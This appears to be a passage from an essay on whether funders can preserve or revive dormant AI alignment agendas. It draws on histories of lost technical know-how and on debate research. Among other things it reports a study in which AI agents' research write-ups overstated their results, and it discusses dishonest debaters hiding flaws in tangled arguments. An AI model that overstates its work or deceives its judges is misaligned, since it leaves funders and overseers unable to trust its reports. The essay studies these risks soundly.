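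*TRUTH is Generated HERE* (McNamara, 2006) describes how the laboratories tried to save what the older designers and engineers knew. Los Alamos scanned documents into electronic archives. Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, videotaped groups of veterans discussing past projects and indexed the transcripts. One retired expert, who told McNamara "This is all in my head," was annotating data from a 1980s test because someone who had never worked on a test might not know to allow for the many things that could affect the data's quality.

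McNamara doubts that the archives achieved much. A memo makes sense to people who are preparing a particular test, and much of its meaning is lost when those people leave. She was more impressed by TITANS, a two-year course at Los Alamos in which novice designers wrote a thesis and defended it before senior ones. The lecturers mixed technical lessons with stories of embarrassing failures and of ideas that had unexpectedly worked. Alignment teams that are about to break up could copy this with little effort by having someone record what they tried and abandoned, though the recordings would be more useful to a newcomer who could also ask questions.

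By 2006 the laboratories were doing better than the designers had feared. Many of the most experienced people had left, and between 1993 and 1996 Los Alamos lost more than 400 scientists and engineers and hired only about 115. Yet nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the American weapons, and Congress was considering a new warhead that the laboratories intended to certify without testing. McNamara attributes this largely to the staff's continued belief in their mission and to the new work that replaced testing.

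Her findings show that the laboratories kept other people's confidence, but not that they deserved it. Without a full test, nobody could catch the kind of mistake that had come to light after the earlier moratorium. The laboratories also preserved much more than a way of talking. The government spent several billion dollars a year on the new programme, and thousands of people went on doing closely related work with the same weapons, though one designer complained that they had become "assessors". This is evidence that a neighbouring practice can keep a community going. A funder who closes an agenda and keeps one well-informed strategist would be attempting something much harder.

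McNamara also noticed that the people most worried about lost knowledge were often those whose skills the laboratory no longer needed, such as the physicists who had built instruments for underground tests. Some of them struggled to find money for their archives and admitted that much of the equipment they were documenting was already becoming obsolete. A funder who asks departing researchers whether their skills are worth preserving should therefore expect them to say yes, and should ask what the skills would be used for.

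### Experts who stopped keeping up

People who once practised a science can also fall behind it. Peter Duesberg, who with Kary Mullis influenced President Mbeki's decision on antiretroviral drugs, made his name studying retroviruses that cause cancer in animals. HIV is also a retrovirus, so his opinion carried weight in 1987, when he argued that it was harmless. He asked, for example, how a virus that seemed to infect so few cells could destroy the immune system.

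Researchers then spent a decade answering such questions. In 1994 a clinical trial found that the drug AZT reduced HIV transmission from mother to baby by about two-thirds, which bore directly on the decision Mbeki faced a few years later. Duesberg could still discuss retroviruses fluently, but he was defending a position he had taken before the trial.

Collins and Evans conclude from the case that people who can speak a field's language should sometimes have no part in its technical decisions. But "outdated" describes Duesberg's knowledge better than Mullis's. Mullis won his Nobel Prize for inventing a way of copying DNA, which HIV researchers adopted to measure the virus, but he had not researched HIV himself. His knowledge of HIV had never been current, and his prize made this easy to overlook.

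Former alignment researchers who now advise funders could lose touch with the field, as Duesberg did, without noticing. A funder can check by asking them which results from the past two years have most affected their view of the agenda. Someone who can't name any may still be an excellent source on its history. If the agenda is completely dormant, however, former researchers may be the most up-to-date experts on it, and a funder would do better to pair them with someone who knows current models than to exclude them.

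### Paying people to carry on

In the early 2000s, most machine learning researchers preferred other methods to neural networks. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which supports groups of scientists over long periods, began a programme on neural computation led by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Its members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The members kept their university posts, so the institute could help them on a modest budget, mainly by bringing them together regularly and supporting some of their research.

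The members had kept training networks and teaching students to do it. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They had much faster processors and far more labelled images than researchers had in the 1990s, and they knew how to use them because the practice had continued. Commentators who only remembered why neural networks had once seemed promising could have told a funder that the new processors might matter, but they could not have built the winning system.

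This is a famous success, and people seldom write histories of unfashionable methods whose supporters met for years without succeeding. The success also depended on universities, which were already paying the members' salaries and sending them students. Alignment theorists who work outside universities lack that support, so a small grant for meetings would do less for them.

### Agent foundations since 2024

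Agent foundations is more like neural networks in 2004 than a truly dormant field. When MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, Demski left along with Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant, the main author of logical induction. According to MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this research producing significant results in time.

*My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, by an anonymous regrantor for Lightcone Commons, lists theoretical work worth supporting, including Demski and Eisenstat's, which has moved from MIRI to an organisation called AFFINE. It also lists Vanessa Kosoy's agenda at the nonprofit ALTER, John Wentworth's research and some of the work at Resolution.

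The regrantor wants to fund only work that might help with AI far more capable than people, which rules out most research on interpretability, control and the testing of current models. That makes the regrantor an unusually promising funder for agent foundations, but most of the grants will be for less than $50,000, which would pay a researcher who costs $200,000 a year for at most three months. Such grants can support someone between jobs, but they can't support a team for a decade unless it receives many in a row.

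The regrantor also thinks that funders worry too much about adverse selection, the risk that projects other funders passed over are mostly bad ones. In the regrantor's experience, many of the best cheap projects go unfunded while prestigious, easily explained ones receive huge sums. A commenter replied that neglect is still evidence, since other grantmakers may have seen drawbacks that the regrantor missed, but that a funder who defers too much counts the same opinions twice. For agent foundations, Open Philanthropy published its reasons in 2016 and 2017, so a new funder can check which still hold.

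One project on the regrantor's list, Alignment Continuity, prepares for the possibility that powerful AI takes longer than expected and leaves more time for ambitious theory. That possibility is the main argument for keeping agent foundations going when its own founders think time is too short. The money will probably achieve little if they are right about timing, but if powerful AI does arrive later, the field will want people who can do the work.

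Those people will need successors. Suppose each member of a three-person team has a 15% chance of leaving the research in any year. The chance that a given member is still there after ten years is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, and the chance that all three have left is about 52%. So a funder who pays for a team but not for recruits has only about an even chance of having anyone left by then.

The regrantor also supports ways into the field for newcomers, including Iliad, which runs conferences on mathematical approaches to alignment, and Principles of Intelligence, whose fellowships bring in researchers from other sciences. The regrantor is willing to pay capable people to learn before they have a plan, but considers courses and materials about superintelligence underdeveloped. A conference can introduce a mathematician to the problems, but picking up the researchers' tacit knowledge probably takes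 a year or two of work with someone like Garrabrant or Kosoy, and there seems to be no public count of how many newcomers get that opportunity.

### The cost of a standing team

An invented example shows when it would be worth paying a team to keep practising. Three researchers at $200,000 a year cost $6 million over ten years. If there is a 20% chance that the field will turn out to need their agenda, and their research is worth nothing otherwise, the funder breaks even when

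0.20 × *V* = $6 million,

where *V* is the value of avoiding a slow restart. So *V* must be at least $30 million.

Part of that value is the cost of the restart itself. Suppose that rebuilding the agenda from nothing would take ten researchers three years, which at the same salaries would also cost $6 million, and that the standing team would make all of this unnecessary. The other $24 million would have to come from having the agenda ready three years sooner, or $8 million for each year:

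| Chance that the field needs the agenda | Value of avoiding a restart needed to break even | Value needed for each year saved |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $120 million | $38 million |
| 10% | $60 million | $18 million |
| 20% | $30 million | $8 million |
| 50% | $12 million | $2 million |

If an agenda proved essential to controlling very capable AI, funders who already give about $1.85 billion a year would presumably pay much more than $38 million to have it a year earlier. The decision to keep an agenda alive is therefore unlikely to depend on the value of the time saved. The probability that the agenda will prove essential is more doubtful, and its supporters will tend to overestimate it. Dewey gave agent foundations research a 10% chance of helping significantly, which is a slightly different measure, but the estimate suggests that 20% would be generous.

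The team would do research while it waited, and if that research were worth half of what it cost, the value required at 20% would fall from $30 million to $15 million. But good records might shorten a restart from three years to two, in which case keeping the team would save only two years. A team that had fallen out of touch with current models might save even less.

Researchers are probably scarcer than money. Keeping three researchers on each of the field's roughly 70 agendas would cost $42 million a year, about 2% of this year's giving, but it would occupy 210 researchers, many of whom would have to leave work that looks more useful now. A funder can sensibly do this for a few agendas, preferably those that take longest to learn and have the fewest related agendas from which researchers could transfer.

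The 20% figure also depends on somebody noticing when the field needs the agenda. A fluent strategist can do this without being able to do the research, if they keep talking to the team and to people who work on current models. If there were only an even chance of anyone noticing, the 20% would become 10%, and avoiding a restart would have to be worth $60 million.

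## Restarting an agenda from its papers

Most funders won't pay a team to wait in case a dropped agenda looks useful again. If it does, they will have its papers and code, perhaps a strategist who remembers it, and contact details for its former researchers, who now do other work.

### What a restart needs

Suppose a team that built lie detectors for AI models broke up in 2027, and somebody wants to revive its work in 2031. Four things have to go right for the revival to succeed.

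Somebody has to notice that the agenda is worth reviving, which requires knowing why it stopped and whether that reason still holds. If the team gave up because AI companies wouldn't let it study the internals of their best models, and the companies now allow it, the work may deserve another try. A fluent outsider can notice this as well as anyone, and perhaps better than a former member who has stopped following the subject. It would help if the funder had asked the departing team to write down what would have to change before anyone tried again.

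The funder then has to choose people. An outsider who talked to the old team for years knows who ran the experiments and who mostly wrote them up, which a list of authors doesn't show. The outsider can also ask former members to interview candidates. Without that help, the outsider could reject obviously unqualified applicants but would struggle to choose between two good ones.

The new researchers have to recover the original team's methods. The outsider can tell them which approaches the team tried first and what worried it most, but can't show them how to do the work.

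Finally, somebody has to recognise progress. At first the test is simply whether the new team can reproduce the old team's results, which an outsider can check if the old team left its figures. Once the new team goes further, telling a real advance from a misleading score usually takes someone who has done similar research.

A restart fails if any of these steps fails. If the chances of success are 50% for noticing, 80% for choosing people, 40% for recovering the methods and 80% for recognising progress, the restart has a 13% chance of succeeding. A strategist who raises the first figure to 90% brings the total to 23%, and a former researcher who raises the third to 80% brings it to 26%. With both, it is 46%. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a funder who keeps a strategist should also pay a former researcher or two to stay available.

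### The laser that nobody built from print

The best evidence that papers are not enough comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a study of how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in early 1970, after two years of secrecy. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all seven, and later at five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

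The device was small and fairly cheap, and anybody who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, even with access to preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from visits and telephone calls, and in four of the twelve transfers Collins traced, someone had worked for a time at the other laboratory.

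Secrecy explains part of this. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory said that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor had to know what to ask.

But even people who wanted to help often didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which one group of builders found impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. In another case, success depended on an electrical property of the transformer that people then considered insignificant. A scientist from the Canadian laboratory spotted it only because he had experience of these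 lasers.

Collins also found that every laboratory that passed on the skill had a working laser of its own. Scientists twice tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and failed both times. This is the closest thing to direct evidence on whether a fluent strategist could pass on a dormant agenda's methods. It is discouraging, but it consists of two anecdotes, and nobody recorded how fluent the would-be teachers were.

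Collins did not claim that papers could never be enough, since a capable laboratory might reinvent the device. One British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. He had also chosen to study a new experimental technique because hidden skills would be easy to see in one. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, but the American group that set out to follow it still began by telephoning its authors. People restarting an alignment agenda could usually do the same, because its former researchers will often still be working nearby. A strategist who can't teach the method can still direct them to those researchers.

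Learning can take much longer when contact is rare. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) describes a Moscow State University group's measurements of how long a small sapphire crystal vibrates after being set ringing. Western physicists couldn't match the Russian figures for about twenty years, until the summer of 1999. Part of the skill was supporting the crystal without absorbing its energy. Collins attributes the failure only partly to missing tacit knowledge, and the Russian method had never been dormant.

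Alignment experiments are easier to copy than work on lasers or crystals, because a new team can run the same code on the same model. But a team reviving a lie detector from 2027 would have to make it work on the models of its own day, and it might then discover that the method depended on something nobody had written down.

### Relearning how to make Fogbank

American weapons engineers made a similar discovery with Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 submarine warhead. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a programme to refurbish the warheads and needed more Fogbank. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, the NNSA had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and the only production facility that remained was a small pilot plant.

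The NNSA recognised the risk and planned to open a new factory early enough for two years of practice, relearn the process in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. But the factory opened about a year late, and the NNSA moved money from the pilot plant to other programmes. It also dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

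In March 2007 the NNSA found problems in the final batches. The first refurbished warhead, due that September, was a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million:

| Extra spending | Cost |
|---|---|
| Fixing Fogbank production | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute after all | $23 million |
| Keeping the assembly plant ready while it waited | $24 million |

Less than a third of the money was spent on solving the production problem itself. An estimate of a restart's cost should therefore include the people who can't do their own jobs until the restart succeeds.

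The NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In answers reprinted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, as *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the ordinary challenges of starting to produce a complex material, though it conceded that retirements had made the task harder. It also said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The Center had already argued, in *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009), that the audit revealed bad management but did not show a loss of expertise.

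The audit gives this view some support, because the factory's delay almost exactly matched the warhead's. The NNSA also had an obvious interest in denying that it had lost a weapons secret. But it had set aside two years for practice because it knew the expertise was gone. With experienced staff, the factory's delay would probably have done less damage.

Los Alamos later explained in its weapons journal that the original process had left an impurity in the material. A later stage of production depended on that impurity, although nobody had realised this in the 1980s. The new process removed more of it, which made the final product worse. Once the engineers understood this, they added the impurity on purpose.

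Neither better records nor the retired staff could have supplied this information, because the old factory had made good Fogbank without anyone knowing why it worked. Something similar could happen to the lie detector. It might have worked because older models represented memorised statements differently from invented ones, and a new training method might have removed that difference. A new team would see the detector fail and could easily conclude that the idea had never been any good.

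### Three physicists and the public literature

The strongest counter-example also comes from nuclear weapons. In the Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964, the Livermore laboratory asked two young physicists with no weapons background to produce a credible bomb design from unclassified sources. A third joined the next year, one of the first two later left, and the team finished in 1967. One of the physicists recalled a Livermore weapons designer telling them that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". A State Department notice described the design as "workable" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2025).

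The historian Alex Wellerstein is more doubtful. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012) concludes that there is no evidence that the design succeeded and no proof that it failed. The government has blacked out most of the evaluation, and a surviving passage says that confidence in the design's predicted performance seemed unwarranted. Documents published since 2012 show that officials who knew the classified details called the design a success, which makes success more likely. But nobody built the device, and nearly all the problems with the TEA laser arose during building.

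Besides using a library, the physicists could describe a test in writing and have anonymous weapons designers calculate the result, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026). Livermore required written exchanges so that facial expressions could not give anything away, but the physicists still got reliable answers from experts. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not known at the start. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, the official who introduced their briefings suggested not, because the laboratory had picked unusually able ones.

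The experiment is good evidence that able people can reinvent lost design knowledge if they have a clear goal and someone to correct their mistakes. It is weaker evidence for Nautilus's conclusion that know-how was not the limiting factor for a country that wanted a bomb, since making one takes skills beyond design.

Theoretical alignment research is more like this design exercise than like the laser, because its results are also on paper. A few strong mathematicians could probably reconstruct most of MIRI's theorems from the published work. But they wouldn't know whether the goal was achievable, and no one could calculate for them whether a proposed definition captures good reasoning.

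### Whether debate was ever dormant

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an alignment agenda in 2018, when all three worked at OpenAI. In a debate, two AI systems argue, and each can attack the weakest step in the other's case, so a human judge who couldn't answer the question alone may have to check only that step. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute later took up the idea, so it might look like a revived agenda.

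But research on debate never stopped. In 2020 Evan Hubinger proposed a related scheme based on a market, and in 2022 another group reported that two-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites both, along with larger experiments that followed. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in experiments from 2023 and 2024 did better after hearing two models debate than after hearing a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

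The agenda is now active. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), published in September, came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute. In October, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reported that debate made human judges more accurate but had mixed effects on weaker AI judges, some of which got worse. In November, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argued that the theory should focus on what an AI system has learned about the world that people haven't, rather than on its advantage in computing power.

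Irving mattered most to the theory. He moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and then to the UK institute, taking work on debate with him. He co-wrote theoretical papers with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

One problem they tackled is the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater may give an argument so long and tangled that the honest one knows it is wrong but can't find the faulty step. The 2025 paper made progress by having one debater break a claim into parts while the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) explains that the original aim was stronger, because it required that a debater's best strategy not depend on what the opponent does. The paper's new protocol provides guarantees of that kind.

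The experiments depended less on Irving. None of the three people who proposed debate was an author on the main experiments with human and AI judges in 2023 and 2024. The basic experiment is easy to describe and needs only a few language models, a set of questions and some judges, so a competent team can start from the published account. These teams could also ask the founders about anything the papers left out, and some of the experimenters worked at DeepMind, where Irving had been. Debate is therefore good evidence that an agenda can continue outside the organization where it began and be taken up by people other than its founders, but nobody has had to restart it after everyone who knew the work had left.

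### Revivals by people outside the founders' circle

There seems to be no public example of people reviving a dormant alignment agenda without any link to its founders. The closest cases all kept some of the original people or their colleagues. Irving stayed involved in debate, and several of MIRI's former researchers continued agent foundations elsewhere. When OpenAI's Superalignment team broke up, other groups were already doing similar work.

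This doesn't show that such a revival is impossible. Alignment is a young field, so few agendas have been dormant for long. The field is also so small that most people in it have met or are linked through a colleague, so there are few strangers who could revive an agenda. Some revivals may also go unnoticed. A researcher who has a good idea in 2031 may never learn that somebody tried it in 2019, or may give it a new name because funders prefer new ideas.

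A funder could test whether an agenda can be restarted from its papers by giving a dormant agenda's papers to two able researchers from another field for six months, letting them question its former members only in writing, and asking those members to judge the results. At $200,000 per researcher per year, the salaries would cost $200,000, far less than many of Coefficient Giving's individual grants. The result would be better evidence about restarts in alignment than the cases of lasers and warheads.

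### What AI systems can supply

The new researchers might also be AI systems. A model can read all of an agenda's papers in minutes and run the code the same day. Work done with coding agents also leaves logs of failed attempts, a kind of record the laser builders never kept. The logs won't include a researcher's reasons for losing faith in an approach unless the researcher told the agent, but they should make the methods much easier to recover.

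AI systems can already carry out the steps of research. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which invents ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a conference workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. That is a low bar, and a workshop reviewer doesn't have to decide whether a line of work deserves three more years.

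Kirgis and colleagues set a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, even with thousands of dollars of computing. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

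Inventing a method from nothing is harder than reviving one from its papers. Two newer models that Epoch tested already knew about the human method, so their attempts were closer to a restart. They did better but didn't fully solve the task. The test covers only one method, and models are improving so quickly that the figures may not hold for long.

The agents' write-ups also overstated their results, which is a more serious finding for funders. A fluent outsider who relies on agents to revive an agenda would have to judge their reports, and this is where the outsider most needs help. In the Kirgis study, the original researchers were there to reject the work. If a team were really gone, there might be nobody to catch the flaws in a persuasive report before it reached a funder.

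A departing team could reduce this danger by giving the funder a few unpublished results in a sealed file. Any person or machine that later claimed to have revived the agenda would have to work on the same questions, and the funder could compare their answers with the sealed results. This would test only whether a new team could reach the old team's standard. It would also keep some findings from the rest of the field, so the sealed results should probably be minor ones.

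### Proof and research taste

AI's record in mathematics this autumn is far better. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous question about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians found with AI, followed in November.

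The same generation of models that produced OpenAI's proof struggled with open-ended AI research. One likely reason is that mathematical proofs can be checked reliably, whereas no comparable program can check whether an experiment was worth running. OpenAI also released a formal version of its proof for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. With such a check, a model can make thousands of attempts and discard the ones that fail, and a funder who can't follow the argument can still trust the result.

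Researchers call the ability to make that second kind of judgement "taste". Part of taste is choosing which experiment to run next towards a fixed goal, and models can learn this from practice because the score eventually shows whether they chose well. Choosing the goal is harder, and people still do it at AI companies. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, reports that in some projects AI systems propose and test ideas while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

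Alignment agendas differ in how much they depend on each, and many contain both:

| Type of work | How people recognise success | What AI systems can do in a restart | What the funder still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems about debate or ideal reasoning | A computer checks the proof | Repair old proofs and find new ones | Someone to judge whether the definitions matter |
| Experiments with a fixed target, such as finding planted flaws | The score on cases the team hasn't seen | Do the engineering and run many of the experiments | Someone to notice when a good score is misleading |
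| Open-ended experiments | Experienced researchers find the result convincing | Do the engineering | Experienced researchers to choose questions and reject weak results |
| Conceptual work in ordinary prose | Other researchers adopt the argument, often slowly | Suggest cases and objections | Researchers with a record of good arguments |

Agent foundations belongs mostly in the first row. In 2016, a reviewer found gaps in one of MIRI's proofs. A current model could probably find, and perhaps repair, such gaps in an afternoon. But Daniel Dewey's main doubt was whether the agenda's formal descriptions would ever apply to real AI systems, and a correct proof can't settle that. A revival that relied on AI could produce hundreds of new theorems without making the agenda any more useful.

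Research on debate is split between the rows because an AI system could prove that a new protocol works if the judge behaves as the theory assumes, but only experiments with people can show whether real judges behave that way.

AI may also change whether a funder should keep a team active. In the earlier example, where the chance of needing the agenda was 20%, keeping the team paid off if avoiding a restart was worth $30 million: $6 million for the restart itself and $8 million for each of the three years saved. Suppose AI cut the restart to one year and $2 million. Keeping the team would then pay off only if avoiding that one year of delay was worth $28 million. For an agenda made up mostly of theorems, good records would therefore look like the better choice unless a year's delay was very damaging. For an agenda that depends on taste, the restart would probably take nearly as long as before,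 and the case for keeping the team would hardly change.
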